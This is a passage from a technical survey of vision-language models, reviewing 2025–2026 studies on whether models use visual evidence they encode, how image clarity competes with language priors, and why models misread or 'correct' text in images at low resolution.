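In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test by looking for the correct answer itself. They used questions about the colour, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 photographs. At every layer of the language model, they applied the logit lens to the visual tokens inside the object's outline. For a yellow car, they counted how many competing colour words ranked below "yellow". A small classifier then combined the results from all the layers to predict whether the evidence was there, and a similar one checked whether the tokens identified the object as a car. In the models they studied, the image comes before the question, so the visual tokens cannot contain hints from the question's wording.

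By this measure, the evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. The probe makes mistakes, so Veikherman and colleagues also derived bounds. Let μ be the true share of errors in which the evidence is present. The lower bound is

μ ≥ 1 − P(probe finds nothing) / P(probe finds nothing after the object is degraded)

Both probabilities refer to images the model got wrong. The evidence is missing in a share 1 − μ of these errors. If the probe correctly finds nothing in a fraction s of those, it finds nothing in at least (1 − μ) · s of all errors. Nobody can observe s directly, so Veikherman and colleagues assume it is at least as high as the rate at which the probe finds nothing after they blur or partly cover the object, since some evidence may remain. Suppose the probe finds nothing in 15% of the errors, and in 60% of them after blurring. Then at most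 15/60 = 25% of the errors lacked the evidence, so μ is at least 75%. The actual lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

These figures are stronger evidence than Zhang's blur detector that the model has information it doesn't use, although they depend on the assumption about s. They also apply only to the properties of objects large enough for people to have outlined and labelled. Small print that disappears when an image is resized is lost rather than unused, and text in images may take a different route through the network.

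In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) showed ten models pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana, alongside the normal version. The models' activations for the two versions were about equally far apart when they succeeded and when they failed (the ratio between the two was 0.81 to 1.20). If the failures had happened because the models hadn't registered the blue, the activations should have been more alike in those cases. Across models, success correlated much more strongly with how far the answer based on the image (blue) was ahead of the answer based on prior knowledge (yellow) at the last layer (0.85) than with how strongly the network had encoded the difference between the pictures (0.20).

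### How clear images and strong priors compete

Vankadaru and DuTell studied what determines whether a model uses visual evidence when it is present. They tested eleven open models with eight designs, including a Q-Former, a resampler, cross-attention and a model without an encoder. They used images that conflict with what a model would expect, such as a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder, and kept those where the model gave the expected answer ("parrot") when it had no image. That left about 400 conflicts per model in the main dataset. With the image, the models gave the answer it supported in 64% to 82% of cases.

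The probability that the image wins roughly follows

log(P / (1 − P)) = a · log τ − b · π + c

where τ measures the clarity of the image and π the strength of the prior. For an image blurred with strength σ, τ = 1/(1 + σ²). To get π, Vankadaru and DuTell ask the question without the image and take the score of the expected answer minus that of the image's answer, relative to the average over all conflicts. The weights a and b say how much each cue counts.

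The two terms add, so a given blur multiplies the odds by the same factor whether the prior is weak or strong. With a = 0.3, close to the fitted value for LLaVA-1.5, and a blur of σ = 8, τ is 1/65 and the blur multiplies the odds by 65^−0.3 ≈ 0.29. That lowers an image's chance of winning from 80% (odds of 4 to 1) to 53%, or from 50% to 22%.

Both weights were clearly above zero in every model except Gemma 3, whose prior weight was not. The effect of the prior seems to be causal, at least in the three LLaVA-type models where Vankadaru and DuTell tested it. When they added words to the statement to make the expected answer more or less likely, the models' decisions shifted accordingly. But the rule predicts individual answers poorly. On conflicts left out of the fit, the two cues together explain only 3% to 10% of the deviance, the counterpart of variance for yes-or-no outcomes.

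Blurring an image before it is resized can also give misleading results. Three of the models shrink every image to 224 or 336 pixels a side, which removes most of a blur applied to the full-size picture. Their clarity weights were close to zero when Vankadaru and DuTell blurred the original, but rose to between 0.31 and 0.33 when they blurred the resized version.

They ran a simpler version of the experiment on three frontier models through the developers' APIs:

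| Model | Image wins, clear | Image wins, strongest blur | Clarity weight a | Prior weight b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90% | 76% | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92% | 84% | 0.18 | 0.07 (interval includes zero) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95% | 91% | 0.18 | 0.11 (interval includes zero) |

Image clarity plainly matters for these models too. The evidence on the prior is weaker, partly because the APIs don't provide a usable score for every answer. Vankadaru and DuTell substituted the average prior of the open models, which may differ from a much larger model's prior. Gemini returns some token probabilities, and when they used its own prior, the weight on it was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero. The percentages exclude the 10% to 12% of replies to clear images that matched neither answer.

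### The object that contradicts the prior

Most of the image's influence comes from the object that contradicts the prior, such as the eagle in the pirate picture. Blurring only that object lowered the margin, which is the score of the image's answer minus that of the prior's, by 0.59 to 1.91 logits on average in the eleven models. Turning the object grey also lowered the margin in most models, while turning an equal area elsewhere grey moved it by at most 0.13. When the whole picture was blurry, restoring just the object, about a tenth of the pixels, made the image's answer win 10 to 35 percentage points more often.

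Vankadaru and DuTell predicted that sharpening an already clear object or raising its contrast would make models follow the image more often, but the prediction failed on all nine models they tested. Cropping the picture to the object made eight of the nine follow the image less often. After cropping, the models began to follow some images they had previously overridden, but stopped following a larger number.

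These results seem to conflict with Zhang's, where blurring the relevant region often changed almost nothing. The difference is partly due to the choice of questions, since every conflict has a visible object that matters. The measures also differ. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.999 with a clear image and 0.995 with a blurred one. The margin between "yes" and "no" has fallen by 1.6 logits, as much as it does when an eagle is blurred, but the VSI is only 0.002. A confident model can therefore respond to the region and still count as insensitive. Large shifts in the margin also rarely change the answer. Turning the object grey reversed only 6% to 11% of the decisions that had favoured the image.

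### Where the evidence reaches the answer

To locate the evidence inside the network, Vankadaru and DuTell ran each model on a clear image and overwrote some of its activations with those from a greyscale copy. They did this in one band of layers at a time, either at the image positions or at the answer position, where the model produces the next token. If overwriting the activations in one place had the same effect as showing the model the greyscale image, that place held the evidence.

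In the early layers, all of the effect came from the image's positions, and in the late layers, most or all of it came from the answer position. The two curves crossed between 53% and 74% of the way through the network. They had to cross somewhere, because the image enters at the first layer and the answer comes out of the last, so the finding is the depth of the crossing and how similar it is across such different designs. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) reports nearly the same range, 54% to 70%, for three models that judged whether an input was safe. Copying the final token's activation from the run on a safe image into the run on a hazardous one had almost no effect on the verdict before that depth, but restored the "safe" verdict almost completely after it.

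Attention heads then shift the model's output towards the answer shown in the image. A head is one of the parallel units in a self-attention layer, and each computes its own weighted mixture of vectors. For each model, Vankadaru and DuTell picked the 20 heads that most strongly favoured the image's answer. In seven of the eight designs, replacing these heads' output with its average reversed 4% to 25% of the answers that had followed the image, usually far more than replacing random heads from the same layers did. Gemma 3 was again the exception.

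Amplifying the same heads threefold recovered only 12% to 33% of the cases in which the prior had overridden the image. Amplification can only scale what the heads already contribute, which may be too little to overcome the prior's lead. The median lead in these cases was between 1.8 and 4.2 logits, depending on the model. If the prior leads by 3 and the heads contribute 1 towards the image, tripling their contribution adds 2 and the prior still leads by 1. The method also didn't transfer well to a second dataset, where the chosen heads beat random ones in only five of nine models and amplifying them made too many correct answers wrong.

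The evidence seems to take the same route when the image agrees with the prior. It reached the answer position at about the same depth, and removing the heads lowered the margin by a similar amount. Vankadaru and DuTell conclude that prior override happens on the model's ordinary pathway for reading images. If so, there is no separate override mechanism to switch off. Some of their other findings apply less widely. When they tested three LLaVA-type models on yes-or-no questions about ordinary photographs, the relevant object no longer mattered more than the rest of the picture. Of the 19 tests they specified in advance, seven failed outright and only two succeeded on every model.

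### A swap that changed nothing

Activation patching has also produced an apparently contrary result. Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, examined 200 wrong POPE answers from each of three models, LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. In 68% to 91% of these errors, the correct answer ranked first in at least one middle layer, according to the logit lens. But patching those layers changed only 0 of 50 answers for LLaVA, 0 of 44 for Qwen and at most 1 of 50 for InternVL3. Zhang concludes that the middle layers encode the correct answer but that this encoding does not drive the output.

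Both halves of the conclusion are uncertain. The middle layers had ranked "yes" first in 95% to 100% of cases where a model wrongly said "no", but had ranked "no" first in fewer than 5% of cases where it wrongly said "yes". This is the expected pattern if the middle layers favour "yes" whatever the image shows. LLaVA's results fit this explanation closely. Of its 200 errors, 148 (74%) were wrong "no" answers, and the reported share of errors in which the middle layers had ranked the correct answer first was 74.5%.

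The same lean towards "yes" could explain the results of a repair that Zhang tried on LLaVA, adding a middle layer's scores to the final ones. The repair corrected 86% of the errors that Zhang classed as "encoded but disconnected", all of which were wrong "no" answers, but it corrected none of the wrong "yes" answers. Pushing every answer towards "yes" would also correct only wrong "no" answers. Zhang does not claim that the repair improves overall accuracy.

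The patching test has its own problem, because on yes-or-no questions it was likely to give a null result whether or not the middle layers matter. Suppose there is a chair in the picture and the model says "no". Zhang copied activations into this run from a run on a picture without a chair, where the model had correctly said "no". Even if the copied activations fully determined the answer, it would have stayed "no", and the test counted only a change to "yes" as a success. Zhang chose pairs with different correct answers so that the second picture could not simply impose its own correct answer.

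One attention head in InternVL3 did change 26% of answers in this test. In a repeat with new pairs, it changed 32%, compared with 14% for random noise of the same size. The head attends almost entirely to its own position and does not encode "yes" or "no", so part of its effect may come from disturbing the computation.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues avoided the problem by using pairs of images with different answers. They copied activations from the model's run on a yellow banana into its run on a blue one and counted how often its answer changed from "blue" to "yellow". Copying activations at only the last position changed the answer in 0% to 1% of cases, while copying them across the whole sequence changed it in 60% to 84%. Nearly all of the effect came from the image tokens rather than the text.

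Whether a swap changes the answer therefore depends as much on its position and layer as on the information swapped. A swap at the last position has no effect until the evidence has moved there from the image tokens. Zhang patched one position at a time, which would have missed evidence spread over many visual tokens even with better pairs. Across the studies, the evidence is often inside the network when the answer is wrong. *Encoded but Disconnected* strongly suggests that this evidence can also determine the answer.

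### Guessing from the text or inventing an image

It is unclear whether a model producing a mirage imagines a typical image, as Ahmed and colleagues assume, or just pairs questions with common answers. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) proposes that both happen. Sometimes the model answers from the wording alone, which the paper calls textual bias. In the spurious-image case, the model builds a false image in its internal representations and answers from that.

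They looked for signs of this while an image was present. They labelled a reply mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and non-mirage if the model without the image said it couldn't tell. Slightly rewording a question sometimes switched the behaviour, which produced pairs with the same image and nearly the same question but different labels. They then used a linear probe to distinguish the two kinds of reply based on the language model's activations, and compared it with a classifier that used only the text of the reply. They tested Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B.

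| Benchmark | Ovis: probe | Ovis: text only | Qwen: probe | Qwen: text only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 75% | 62% | 72% | 59% |
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 65% | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| MedXpertQA (medical exams) | 68% | 67% | 57% | 45% |

The activations carry some information beyond the wording, but the advantage is small except on VQA-RAD. Other probes reached up to 97% using the difference between activations with and without the image. This score is less impressive than it looks because the labels also come from comparing the replies with and without the image.

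Ben-Levi and colleagues found no sign of mirages in the vision encoder or the connector. The matched pairs could not have shown any there, because both halves of a pair use the same image and the encoder receives only the image, so its output is the same for both.

The case for invented images rests on the differences between benchmarks. Ben-Levi and colleagues define a Prior Harnessing Index (PHI):

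PHI = log p(a* | Q) − log p(a* | Q∅)

where a* is the correct answer, Q the question without its image, and Q∅ an empty prompt such as "What is the answer?" For Ovis, the index averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the question text typically made the correct answer about 3.3 times as likely. On VQA-RAD it averaged −0.41, so the text made the correct answer less likely. GPT-5-mini also judged that 98% of the VQA-RAD questions with mirages needed the image, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro. If the text does not supply the answer, Ben-Levi and colleagues reason, the model must be working from a false image.

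That does not follow, because the index tracks only the correct answer, and a model can have a strong text prior for a wrong one. If the wording of a radiology question suggests pneumonia but the scan is normal, a model guessing from the text alone would have a low index and still produce a confident mirage. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the split as a hypothesis and say that testing it would require interventions such as patching or ablation. For now, the activations don't distinguish a model that imagines a typical scan from one that has learned which answer is typical.

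### Can the model use what a probe finds?

A probe has its own weights, trained to find a particular pattern in the vectors. The language model may have no weights that respond to that pattern. The vectors would then contain the information, but the model could not extract it, so calling it "unused" would be misleading. Making the model rely more on the image would not help, and developers would have to retrain the connector or the language model.

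This objection applies most strongly to Zhang's blur detector, because its design doesn't require the language model to be able to read the signal. It applies less to the test by Veikherman and colleagues, which uses the model's own output layer, though the model doesn't normally use that layer to read words off visual tokens. They answer the objection better with an intervention. When they increased attention to the relevant object, they corrected errors at twice the rate where the probe had found evidence as where it had not, so at least some of what the probe found was usable.

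Another way to test whether a model saw the evidence is to ask it, which requires no probe. *When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used pictures such as one of women playing soccer on a beach while men play volleyball. Given the sentence "Some women are playing __ on the beach", a model may wrongly fill in "volleyball". When four models made errors of this kind, they still answered questions such as "Is soccer being played in the image?" correctly in 64% to 93% of cases. But the correct answer was always "yes", so the models may simply tend to agree. When the correct answer was "no", as for "Are the women playing volleyball?", they were right in only 16% to 30% of cases. A general tendency to agree can't fully explain these low scores, because the same models got 53% to 61% of such questions right for pictures where they had not made the fill-in error.

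The most direct evidence comes from splitting Vankadaru and DuTell's conflicts by whether the image or the prior won. When the prior won, evidence from the image still reached the answer position, at about the same depth as when the image won. The model did use the image in those cases, but the prior outweighed it. However, the analysis included only conflicts in which turning the image grey moved the margin by at least half a logit (162 of 425 for LLaVA-NeXT). In the rest, the image may have had very little influence.

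Conversely, if cutting one route from the image doesn't change the answer, the model may still have used the image. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows that text tokens can pick up enough visual information for a correct answer when the direct route from the image is cut. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) shows that timing also matters. When Qwen2.5-VL-32B could no longer attend to the image once it began answering counting questions, its short answers were as accurate as before, because it had already gathered what it needed while processing the question. Blocking the image at that earlier stage did lower accuracy. When the model reasoned step by step, blocking the image from the start of the answer also lowered accuracy. On questions about computer-generated scenes, most of that loss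 disappeared if the block began after 64 tokens, because by then the model had often written down the colours it needed and could count from its own text.

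## Why do models misread text in images?

### How small the letters become

An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch is 2,480 by 3,508 pixels, and lower-case letters in 10-point type are about 20 pixels tall. Fitting the page into LLaVA-1.5's 336-pixel square input means shrinking it by a factor of 3,508 / 336 ≈ 10.4. That leaves the letters about 2 pixels tall, which is too small to tell an "e" from a "c".

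The encoder cuts the 336-pixel square into patches 14 pixels wide, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 visual tokens. If the software keeps the page's proportions, the page fills 17 of the 24 columns and the rest is padding. Each patch covers a square of paper about 12 millimetres wide, enough for about 20 characters over three lines of print.

One remedy is tiling, as in Granite 4.0 3B Vision, where the encoder processes the page in separate squares that can each keep more detail. Tiling doesn't guarantee full resolution, though. According to OpenAI, the software for GPT-5.1 first shrinks a large image until its shorter side is 768 pixels, then divides it into 512-pixel tiles. The A4 page becomes 768 by 1,086 pixels, with letters about 6 pixels tall. It takes six tiles, for a total of 70 + 6 × 140 = 910 tokens.

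Native-resolution encoders, such as those in the Qwen models, accept images of varying size and produce more tokens for larger ones. Doubling the height of the letters quadruples the number of tokens, so developers set a limit per image. Claude models use one token per 28 × 28 pixels, and the newer ones accept up to 4,784 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Vision* guide. GPT-6 Astra uses patches of 32 × 32 pixels and offers a choice of settings. The last two columns below show the A4 scan under each limit.

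| Model and setting | Limit per image | Page size in pixels | Height of lower-case letters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 336 × 336 pixels | 238 × 336 | 2 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, "low" | 512 × 512 pixels | 362 × 512 | 3 pixels |
| GPT-5.1, tiled | shorter side 768 pixels | 768 × 1,086 | 6 pixels |
| Claude, models before 4.7 | 1,568 tokens | 924 × 1,307 | 7 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | 2,500 patches | 1,334 × 1,888 | 11 pixels |
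| Claude 4.7 and later | 4,784 tokens | 1,623 × 2,296 | 13 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, "original" | 30,000 patches | 2,480 × 3,508 | 20 pixels |

At the "original" setting, the page takes 78 × 110 = 8,580 patches, about three and a half times as many as at "high". Gemini 4 uses roughly 280, 560, 1,120 or 2,240 tokens per image, with 1,120 as the default, according to Google's *Media resolution*. An experimental DeepSeek model from 2026, since retired, used at most 384 tokens per image and shrank large images to the equivalent of about 800 by 800 pixels, according to *DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision Chat Completions API*, documentation from the reseller APIYI. At that size, the letters on the A4 page would be about 5 pixels tall.

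When an image is shrunk, punctuation disappears before letters do. A decimal point about 4 pixels wide on the scan is less than 2 pixels wide after the image is reduced to 924 by 1,307, so a model could easily read £16.40 as £1640. The user may not notice the shrinking, because by default the software does it to large images without an error message. Anthropic warns that shrinking can make text less legible and lets developers ask for an error instead. OpenAI recommends the "original" setting for text extraction and advises enlarging small print.

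Image size affects answers even when no detail is lost. Moving a page by a few pixels shifts its text relative to the patch borders, so a letter that fit inside one patch may now straddle two. In *Can't Find Waldo*, Schild and de Melo (2026) tested ten open models for such effects on 1,000 questions from five benchmarks. They enlarged each image by up to six times without adding detail, or left its pixels unchanged and surrounded it with white space. Depending on the model and the type of change, 29% to 49% of wrong answers became right.

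Schild and de Melo overstate their results when they conclude that only a small fraction of errors come from a basic inability to reason about the question. Some of the questions allow only a few answers, and on a yes-or-no question, any change to a wrong answer makes it right. Correct answers also changed. Pixtral, an open model from 2024, kept 71% of its correct answers on average when the white space extended the image in both directions, but only 52% when it extended the image in one direction, which adds fewer tokens. Schild and de Melo attribute the difference to the image's unusual proportions, so a long till receipt could cause the same problem.

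### When a likely word replaces the printed one

When print is only partly legible, the language prior helps to decide between the possible readings. In simplified form,

P(word | image, context) ∝ P(image | word) × P(word | context)

The first factor on the right describes how well the visible marks fit the word, and the second is the prior. Suppose the café's till misprints the dessert as "lemon trat". After "lemon", the prior might make "tart" 1,000 times as likely as "trat". If the image is sharp and fits "trat" 10,000 times better, "trat" is 10 times as likely overall. If blur reduces the 10,000 to 100, "tart" is 10 times as likely. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, like the rule that Vankadaru and DuTell fitted to prior overrides, although the network doesn't compute the two factors separately.

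If the till had printed "tart" correctly, the same blur would have caused no visible error, because the model's prior favours that word. A model can therefore score well on ordinary text even if it reads poorly. Researchers test for this with text that the prior would not predict.

In *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) changed the words in photographs of signs, such as "MOTEL" to "MMOTEL" and "PULL" to "PULLa". Models such as Qwen2-VL still gave the original words. The models also read real words better than meaningless strings in two existing datasets of photographed text.

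Liu and colleagues then assembled TextHalu-Bench, a benchmark of 1,730 samples with many isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare strings. In some questions the model lists the text in the picture, and in others it picks the correct reading from up to four options. GPT-4o scored 45.3 out of 100 and Qwen2.5-VL-3B 48.3, while people scored 96.8. Both models are now old. The gap between models and people reflects more than the language prior, because they also favoured pictures with low contrast, unusual fonts and partly hidden letters, which are hard to read for other reasons.

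To see where the wrong words arise, they used the logit lens to compare the first wrong token in an answer with the correct one at every layer:

S = P(wrong token) / (P(wrong token) + P(correct token))

Layers that attended more to the image region containing the text tended to have a lower S, with rank correlations between −0.68 and −0.80. Liu and colleagues therefore tried mixing the vectors from the layer that attended most to the text into those of the final layer, at a weight of 10%. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score from 48.3 to 53.8, but LLaVA-NeXT's only from 27.9 to 28.5. Prompting Qwen to examine the text again and check its first answer had almost no effect (48.5). Most errors remained after every remedy, so the correlation with attention may explain only a small part of them.

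### Correcting misprints instead of copying them

In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Mohta and colleagues at Amazon tested the same tendency on 1,706 research papers and GitHub documents. They altered some of the words of four or more letters by replacing the whole word with random letters, scrambling its inner letters or swapping in lookalike letters. "Standard", for example, could become "xkpmewqi", "sdanartd" or "stsnbard". They then asked seven models to convert the page images to Markdown, a simple text format, and to add nothing that was not in the document.

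The next table shows how many F1 points each model lost on the altered research papers compared with the unaltered versions. F1 combines the share of output words that are correct with the share of the page's words that the model found. Every model scored between 89 and 93 on the unaltered versions. A minus sign means the score rose.

| Model | Random letters | Scrambled letters | Lookalike letters | Lookalike errors that restored the original word |
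| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 9.9 | 11.4 | 14.2 | 64% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 1.9 | 6.5 | 12.4 | 80% |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | 4.7 | 8.7 | 8.5 | 38% |
| MinerU2.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 7.6 | 50% |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 63% |
| GLM-OCR | −0.5 | −0.2 | 1.6 | 66% |
| Tesseract | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 15% |

The two Qwen models are general-purpose, the next four are vision-language models built for text extraction, and Tesseract is a traditional OCR program. Lee and colleagues altered about one word in eight. If F1 counts every word equally, a model that miscopied every altered word and no others would lose 11 or 12 points. By that estimate, Qwen3-VL-235B copied hardly any of the lookalike misprints correctly.

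Lookalike letters are also harder to see, so comparing random strings with scrambled words gives better evidence that models correct what they read. Both use ordinary letters in the same print. Qwen3-VL-235B lost only 1.9 points on random strings, which shows that it could usually read the print and spell out nonsense. It lost 6.5 points on scrambled words, and 69% of those errors restored the original word. It did worse on the strings that resembled real words, as one would expect if it were replacing legible text with likelier words.

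The last column of the table gives a share of errors, not an error rate. GLM-OCR made few lookalike errors, but in two thirds of them it restored the original word. Lee and colleagues suggest that training for text extraction reduces this tendency but doesn't remove it. Some of these specialised systems also normally split a page into regions and transcribe each from its own crop, which gives each word more pixels and tokens. The study used a single prompt, so it doesn't show whether explicitly telling models to preserve misprints would help.

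On real receipts, whole substitutions seem to be less common than small misreadings. Pelgrom and Grahn (2025), in *Different Hallucinations calls for Different Solutions*, had GPT-4o extract five values from each of 3,000 Swedish receipts. It made 644 errors in 15,000 values:

- In 403 cases, it found the right item but copied it slightly wrong, for instance with a 3 in place of an 8.
- In 138 cases, it did not identify the item the prompt had asked for.
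- In 103 cases, it gave a word or number that was clearly not a misreading and that Pelgrom and Grahn attribute to its training data.

Four of the five values were numbers or dates, which have no spelling for the prior to correct. The annotators also inferred the cause by comparing the output with the receipt, but a 3 in place of an 8 could still come from the prior if the wrong price was more common.

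### Fewer visual tokens, more guessing

DeepSeek-OCR, an open model from 2025, compresses text to an unusual degree. Its developers proposed storing long texts as pictures, because a picture of a page can need fewer tokens than the words on it. They reported 97% precision when the page had fewer than ten text tokens per visual token. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) investigated how much of this precision came from the image and how much from the language prior.

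Liang and colleagues rendered the text of 112 English pages as clean images and tested three of the model's modes. Tiny represents a page as a 512-pixel square and 64 visual tokens, Small as 640 pixels and 100 tokens, and Base as 1,024 pixels and 256 tokens. They then disrupted the text in several ways, from replacing key words with absurd ones ("published" became "breadboxed") to filling whole pages with random letters.

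| Text on the page | Precision, Tiny | Precision, Small | Precision, Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 88.0% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| Key words replaced with absurd ones | 76.8% | 91.6% | 97.3% |
| Two letters swapped in 10% of words | 78.1% | 88.1% | 93.8% |
| All letters shuffled in 10% of words | 76.7% | 86.6% | 94.0% |
| Random letters throughout | 19.8% | 42.1% | 61.7% |

Many of the errors were real words. The model turned "ayreadl" into "already", "eepetadr" into "expected" and "Squeaker" into "Square". In Tiny mode, swapping letters in a tenth of the words lowered the score by 9.9 points, about what one would expect if the model miscopied all of those words. In Base mode, the score fell by only 4.2 points.

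Liang and colleagues conclude that most of the accuracy in the compressed modes comes from hallucination and not from recognising the print. But a model that scores 20% on random text may have recognised many more than 20% of the letters. If precision counts whole words, one wrong letter makes a word wrong, so a model that reads each letter correctly with probability 0.76 gets a six-letter string right with probability 0.76⁶ ≈ 0.19. In the paper's example, the model read "pWxZCks" as "piwZckus", which keeps most of the letters.

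So the model may read most of the letters from the image and use its prior to correct the rest. This works well on ordinary prose, much as it does for a person reading bad handwriting. It is risky for names, codes and prices, because a wrong version can be as plausible as the right one. Liang and colleagues did not test formulas, program code or dense tables, where the prior should also be less useful.

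The results fit the claim that fewer visual tokens lead to more guessing. The absurd words made almost no difference in Base mode but lowered the score by 11 points in Tiny mode. However, Tiny mode also uses smaller images, in which letters are half as tall as in Base mode, so the experiment can't show whether the model guesses more because it has fewer tokens or because the print is less legible.

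### Do other systems guess as much?

Liang and colleagues compared 13 systems, counting DeepSeek-OCR's Tiny and Small modes as two of them. A selection shows how much they varied:

| System | Precision, ordinary text | Precision, random letters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PaddleOCR-v5 | 94.4% | 89.5% |
| MonkeyOCR, 3B | 97.4% | 80.0% |
| GOT-OCR | 98.0% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98.7% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 98.1% | 46.9% |
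| DeepSeek-OCR, Small | 95.2% | 42.1% |
| HunyuanOCR | 97.8% | 38.0% |

PaddleOCR-v5 is a pipeline, in which one network finds the lines of text and another reads them. Liang and colleagues argue that pipelines are more robust because they separate recognising the letters from predicting the language. Their evidence comes from PaddleOCR-v5 alone. The only other pipeline, MinerU, treated each page as a single block and scored below 10% even on ordinary text. Reading line by line also keeps the letters large, so PaddleOCR-v5 may do better partly because its text is easier to read.

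The other systems read the page end to end, using a single model to turn the image into text. MonkeyOCR lost only 17 points on random letters, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B, with 24 times as many parameters, lost 42. An end-to-end system can therefore copy text literally, but using a larger language model does not ensure that it will.

The Amazon results for random strings are better. Qwen3-VL-235B's loss of 1.9 points suggests that it failed on about one random string in six, compared with more than four in ten for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The models differ in generation and size, and the tests are different too. Lee and colleagues placed random strings among ordinary words, whereas Liang and colleagues filled the whole page with them and mixed capitals with lower-case letters. In small print, a capital "O" looks much like a lower-case "o", and the surrounding letters in a random string don't help a model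 tell them apart.

Liang and colleagues also gave DeepSeek-OCR multiple-choice questions about the pages, with four options each. It answered only about 20% correctly from the images, and only 27.7% when it received the full text instead. They take the first result as evidence that compression destroys the meaning of the text. But the model was evidently bad at answering such questions even with the full text, so the test is weak evidence about what its visual tokens contain.

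### How much text fits in one image?

Liang and colleagues tested the limit of the compression with five stories written by GPT-5.1. They repeated each story until it reached about 20,000 text tokens, then rendered longer and longer portions as images. Precision fell to zero by 8,500 tokens in Tiny, Base and Large modes, and by 10,500 in Small mode.

The output became useless well before that. In one example from Base mode, the transcription was almost perfect at 2,500 tokens. At 3,000 it began with an invented sentence about the growth of the Internet, and at 3,500 it was stuck in a repetition loop. At 8,000 tokens, the model wrote that the text was a placeholder for an image.

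The size of the letters explains part of the collapse. English text of 8,500 tokens has roughly 38,000 characters. On a 1,024-pixel square, that leaves 1,024² / 38,000 ≈ 28 pixels for each character, a box of about 4 by 7 pixels that includes the space between lines. But letter size can't be the only cause, because Large mode uses a 1,280-pixel square, with more than six times as many pixels as Tiny, and it reached zero at the same length. Perhaps the model had seen few pages close to that long in training.

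### Where text enters the language model

The tests so far compare what is on the page with what the model writes. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, looked for the text inside the network. They took photographs that contained signs, labels or screens, and used image-editing software to erase the writing. At each layer, they subtracted the activations for the edited photograph from those for the original:

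Δh = h(original) − h(text erased)

They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which these differences vary most. In Qwen3-VL-4B, a single direction accounted for 72.9% of the variance at layer 17. To test whether the model needed these directions for reading, they removed them while it answered questions about other photographs:

h′ = h − Σᵢ (h · pcᵢ) pcᵢ

Here pcᵢ is one of the directions, and each term in the sum is the part of h that lies along it.

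| Model | Where image features enter | Most sensitive layer (depth) | Loss of reading accuracy, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL3.5-4B | input only | 2 (6%) | 75 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | input only | 8 (25%) | 44 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | input and first three layers | 17 (47%) | 50 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | input and first three layers | 18 (50%) | 70 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | input and first three layers | 26 (93%) | 62 |

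The effect is specific to text, at least compared with other edits. When Steinberg and Gal repeated the procedure, erasing random boxes without text instead of the text, reading accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. It fell by 64 to 70 points with each of three methods of erasing the text.

Steinberg and Gal attribute the differences in depth to architecture. They suggest that Qwen3-VL processes text later than models that receive all image features at the input, because its early layers are still receiving them. The evidence for this is limited, because only one of the three model families adds features in stages. The most sensitive layer also depends on the type of image. For Qwen3-VL-4B, it moved to 11% of the depth on infographics and to 83% on OCRBench, a collection of text-reading tasks.

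Removing the text directions affected other abilities differently in the two models. In Qwen3-VL-4B, removing five directions from layers 17 to 19 lowered accuracy on spatial questions from 81.5% to 79.5%, but raised accuracy on counting from 91.4% to 95.7% and on general questions from 75% to 76%. In InternVL3.5-4B, removing a single direction at layer 2 lowered accuracy on all three, with spatial accuracy falling from 69.2% to 25%. That direction evidently carries much more than text, so part of InternVL's loss in reading may be a general loss of vision.

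Steinberg and Gal suggest that counting improved because text competes with other visual information, but their results make this doubtful. They tried 14 combinations of layers and directions on Qwen3-VL-4B, and the effect on counting ranged from a gain of 6.9 points to a loss of 18.5. Their two lists of results also give different figures for some combinations. For one of them, counting accuracy is 2.1 points above the baseline in one list and 3.5 points below it in the other.

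There is stronger evidence that reading can fail separately from a model's other abilities. Qwen3-VL-4B lost more than half of its reading accuracy while its other scores barely changed. So a model may describe a street correctly but fail to read the signs in it. Steinberg and Gal propose using the method to measure how strongly writing in an image influences a model, for example when an attacker has hidden instructions there.

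### Finding the cause of a wrong transcription

If a model transcribes the café's "fish and rice" as "fish and chips", three changes to the image can help show whether the print was illegible or the model replaced it with a more likely phrase.

The first fix is to send the page at a higher resolution. This helps only if the original file contains the extra detail and the model's settings preserve it. Answers can change with image size alone, so it is worth trying several sizes before drawing a conclusion.

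Another test is to replace the disputed word with random letters in the same font and size, or a disputed price with random digits. The replacement should be about as legible as the original, but the model can't predict it from its prior. Testing several strings is more reliable than testing one, since a model can misread a single string by chance.

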